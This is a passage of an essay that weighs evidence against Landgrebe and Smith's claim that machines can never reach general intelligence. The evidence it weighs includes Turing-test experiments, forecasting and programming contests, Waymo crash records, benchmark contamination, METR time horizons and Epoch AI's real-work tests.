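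Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is as wide as a disk, so nobody can tell which way the ball will go next. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would be unable to predict its path after three or four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise would add only eight or nine predictable bounces.

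This ceiling, like the limit on weather forecasts, applies to both people and machines, so it cannot show that machines must remain below the human level. In the pinball example, a machine with atomic precision could predict about three times as many bounces as the human player. AI Impacts points out that a contest between the two depends on how far humans are below the ceiling. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so a machine can gain nothing there. Heninger and Johnson expect ample room above human performance on many other tasks. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits what a machine could predict, but denies that this would stop a sufficiently intelligent one from outsmarting people.

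Heninger and Johnson note that if chaos makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, it would be harder for a machine to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. People already find it hard to predict one another, as the same reasoning would suggest.

A machine can also deal with chaos by reacting to what it senses instead of predicting far ahead. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands of their simulated fly, turned its starting position by 30 degrees, and replayed the commands with the network's responses switched off. The fly reached 2 per cent of the smells in an arena. With its senses working, it reached 94 per cent from the same position, because it could correct its course. Similarly, good pinball players cannot foresee a dozen bounces, but they watch the ball and use the flippers when it comes near. A machine with a camera and fast motors can do that too.

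## Have machines done what the argument says they cannot do?

No record of the past can prove Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines will never achieve AGI, because the claim covers all of the future. But they have also made narrower claims, which people can test:

- In 2019, they wrote that there were "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly.
- In 2021 and 2022, they argued that machines cannot act reliably in natural surroundings, and used self-driving cars as an example.
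- In 2024, they wrote that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, whereas a general intelligence has to deal with new situations.
- In October 2026, they predicted that machines would not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

### Conversation

When Landgrebe and Smith wrote about dialogue in 2019, the best-known talking machines were voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which came nowhere near human conversation. They gave three reasons for thinking that training would not change this. Dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough data. And people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine could not learn it from their words.

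Six years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported an experiment based on Turing's imitation game. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its games, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

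The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 of these games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23 per cent, so the interrogators were not just guessing. The language models did this well only when they were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. When simply told to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and LLaMa 38 per cent.

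These conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5, which they used because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, won 65 per cent of the short games and 56 per cent of the long ones among people recruited online. The difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with more time helping interrogators.

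Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish. They expected a machine to fail it because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. They let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In 36 final verdicts, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, judges with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly about 20% of the time. The games were also less thorough than their length suggests, since the judges asked only about five questions each. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, which misled them more often than it helped.

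GPT-4.5 easily met Turing's figure of at most 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes, though 25 years later than he predicted. But as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, that figure was only a forecast. Turing's criterion for the test was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as in a game where a man pretends to be a woman.

It is also unclear how much such a test reveals about intelligence. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of conversations and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest the test measures how human a machine seems. The choice of judges matters too. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

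Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that Turing's own version of the test was not a useful criterion for AGI, so they can't be accused of changing their standard in response to today's chatbots. They asked for a machine that can discuss an open-ended variety of topics without requiring special effort from the human. Today's chatbots can discuss that variety of topics, but they do less well at sparing the human effort, because users have to check for invented facts that a competent person would rarely state so confidently.

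The prediction about convincing conversation has therefore failed, at least for conversations of up to 15 minutes. Developers trained a machine to converse convincingly despite the variety of human dialogue and the amount that people leave unsaid. Landgrebe and Smith also used the phrase "full generality", which is harder to test. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a friendship that lasts for months.

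### New situations

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. He held that an animal or person behaves intelligently when it responds suitably, suddenly and without trial and error to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. Testing a machine for this requires problems whose solutions cannot be in its training data.

The organisers of the International Collegiate Programming Contest write new problems for its world finals each year. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve within the five hours allowed, while the best student team solved eleven. The models solved eleven problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest. This is not quite what Scheler had in mind, because a model can try and reject many approaches before it submits anything, although a student can do the same.

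Forecasting is a stricter test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters commit themselves. Contests often use the Brier score, the average of

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

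The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares forecasts by language models and people. In October 2025, it reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Models had already overtaken the general public. The best model score was improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

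The forecasting questions concern politics, markets and wars, which are clear examples of complex systems. A model that learned only from the past of these systems can therefore make useful forecasts about them, nearly as good as those of the best human forecasters. The model and the human forecasters are still often wrong, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect.

They could reply that these problems are new examples of familiar kinds. That is fair, but then their prediction about absent token sequences can't be taken literally. Even with only ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-word passages, so almost every long prompt is a sequence that no model was trained on. Chatbots regularly handle such prompts. The solutions to the newly written contest problems were not in any training data either.

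The prediction has to be about new kinds of situations. There is no agreed way to measure how new a situation is, so a critic can describe almost any success by a machine as a variation on something in its training data. Most human successes could also be described as variations on what people had already learned.

### Open roads

Landgrebe and Smith gave an example of an unforeseen scene: a flock of birds over the road while a child runs after a ball. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

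In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes of these taxis over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures for crashes not reported to the police and for the parts of each city where the taxis drove. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo reported a 91 per cent reduction in serious crashes over 96 million miles, up to June 2025.

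Waymo's record is compared with the average for all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful and sober driver would come closer to it. The taxis also hadn't driven far enough to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only about one death over the distance the taxis had covered.

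Waymo controls some of the conditions its taxis drive in. It maps the streets in detail beforehand, limits where the cars may go, and employs remote staff who respond to requests from the cars. Relying on these staff caused problems during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, and they crossed thousands of such junctions. But many first sent the staff a request for confirmation, a step human drivers didn't need. The requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

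The incident supports Landgrebe and Smith on one point, since an unusual event caused many machines to fail together. But it doesn't outweigh the crash record, which covers 96 million miles of driving, including any encounters with birds, balls and children. Neither the taxis nor human drivers achieve the proof-like reliability that Landgrebe and Smith demand in their book.

### Are the benchmarks valid?

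Much of the evidence that AI is becoming more general comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems used to score models. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 reply that these scores are a poor guide to ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model must change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Developers usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. The best models scored nearly 80 per cent on it.

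In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in the tests or the problem descriptions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The problems and their solutions were public, so the models had probably been trained on them, which researchers call contamination.

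Contamination makes a model look better than it is, whereas most flaws of the kind OpenAI found make it look worse, because the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI found the flawed problems, about 82 or 16 per cent of the 500, among those the model had trouble with. The 59.4 per cent figure is therefore mainly a reason to distrust low scores.

Landgrebe and Smith compare these results with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release in September 2025. They acknowledge that its problems are longer and harder, which accounts for part of the gap. But the figure was out of date long before they cited it, since OpenAI reported 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Developers usually report scores on the public part of the benchmark, so contamination may have contributed to the rise. Even so, the scores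 at release are not evidence of a lasting limit.

Their other examples are harder to dismiss. In one study, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, although knowing a subject is not enough to work out which wrong answers an examiner chose. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method reliably detects contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, in all circumstances. When one model grades another's answers, it tends to favour long answers and those with citations, whether or not they are correct.

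Chatbot Arena avoids a fixed set of questions by letting members of the public choose between two anonymous answers. But some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If twenty equally good versions each get a score with some random error, the highest score will overstate how good they are. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target".

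They write that the failures of benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis, and that an inflated score on SWE-bench Verified "does not show that capability is absent". They also grant that models make smaller but measurable progress on tests that resist contamination. Their case is therefore a good reason to rely on evidence other than benchmarks, such as forecasts, crash records and real work.

They argue that AI-written code has high error rates and too often causes failures once companies use it, and they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. But they also say that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

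### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. One can write such a curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

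where t is the time an expert needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. If β is 1 and h is 27 hours, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take an expert 6¾ hours. Its success rate reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes or less.

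METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

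A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, about as fast as effective compute grows by Genewein and colleagues' estimate. In weather forecasting, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in computing power went with a gain of only one day. The horizon's growth has sped up, whereas a mathematical limit just above the present level would be expected to slow it. A limit could still lie further off.

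The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individuals, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. It also remains untested whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the true doubling time might be different.

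The tasks may also be tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizons people had extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Because Naam compared these figures with extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, the results don't show that METR's figures are wrong by these factors. But they do suggest that a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a system can do any three-day job.

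### Work that is hard to check

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan write of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and on open-ended tasks.

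Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 per cent. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

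These results are the best recent evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The models did worst on tasks where nobody could specify success in advance, and it is also hardest to write down a model of those tasks. A machine that scores 82 per cent but cannot identify a colleague's report as better than its own cannot yet replace that colleague.

But the standard is a specialist research group's, and most people would fail it too. It is therefore higher than the one in the definition of AGI, although a person hired for the job could usually learn to meet it. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The results do not look like evidence of a fixed limit. In February, an Epoch AI researcher had tried to hand over some of his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as well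 as on checkable ones.

The gap has a more ordinary explanation. Developers have improved models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but nobody may know for years whether a research plan was good. People also get little feedback on such decisions, yet some still develop good judgement, so scarce feedback slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

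### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some researchers think the question is settled. In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and the computer scientists Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that, by any reasonable standard, current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing tests.)

Chen and his colleagues start from the standard we apply to people. They argue that general intelligence requires a broad range of abilities with enough depth in each, but not perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It also doesn't require a human kind of mind. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, and Chen's group thinks we should judge machines the same way. They cite the 73 per cent result from the Turing test, along with success in mathematics, science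 and programming. To the objection that language models have no body, they reply that people don't think a physical disability makes someone less intelligent.

Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies answers anyone who thinks intelligence requires movement. It works less well if AGI means handling the problems that humans meet, because many of these are physical, such as fixing a boiler, climbing stairs or looking after small children. Being unable to do some of these things doesn't disqualify a person, because people can usually learn an unfamiliar job within months. Their evidence is mostly about what models can already do, not how well they learn a job over time.

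Epoch AI's results raise a further doubt, because a system with broad knowledge that reliably misses the main finding of its own research may not have "enough depth". The disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means. Someone who defines it by breadth can say it has arrived, while someone who defines it as a machine that could replace most employees can say it has not, even if both accept the same test results.

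Landgrebe and Smith would reject the argument at its first step. In 2024, they called it a mistake to attribute intelligence to a computer because of its output, since the computer only calculates what its parameters determine. But if output is not evidence of intelligence, then no conversation, forecast or journey could count against their thesis, and the thesis is no longer about what machines can do.

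### What would refute the impossibility claim?

Output counts under their own definition, because a machine qualifies as an AGI if it copes with the problems around us about as adequately as humans do. A machine that did so would refute the claim, however it worked internally.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to naming a test at the end of their 2026 reply. They predict that machines will fail evaluations that use data held back from training, that people renew continually, and that developers cannot optimise for. ForecastBench already comes close to this description, since its questions concern events that have not happened yet.

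But earlier in the same discussion, Landgrebe and Smith ask whether anyone can design tests that detect lasting reliability in a changing world without the tests becoming targets themselves, and they are confident that no one can. Together, the two statements mean that no test result could count against their thesis, because a failure would support it and a pass would be taken to show that the test had become a target. They also set no pass mark, human comparison group or date.

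Landgrebe and Smith's opponents have a similar problem. No failure can refute the belief that AGI is possible, because anyone who holds it can say that AGI will come later. But if Landgrebe and Smith say beforehand what would count as a success, a single success would refute them, which makes their claim bolder.

A test would not be hard to propose. An employer could give a machine and several new recruits the same unfamiliar office job for a year. All contact would be in writing, and the managers would not know which worker was the machine. The job would change as customers, colleagues and rules changed, so nobody could train for it on a fixed set of questions. If the machine did as well as the typical recruit in a wide range of such jobs, Landgrebe and Smith could still point to the playground, where somebody has to catch a child who falls off the climbing frame. Testing that would require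 a robot and the parents' consent.
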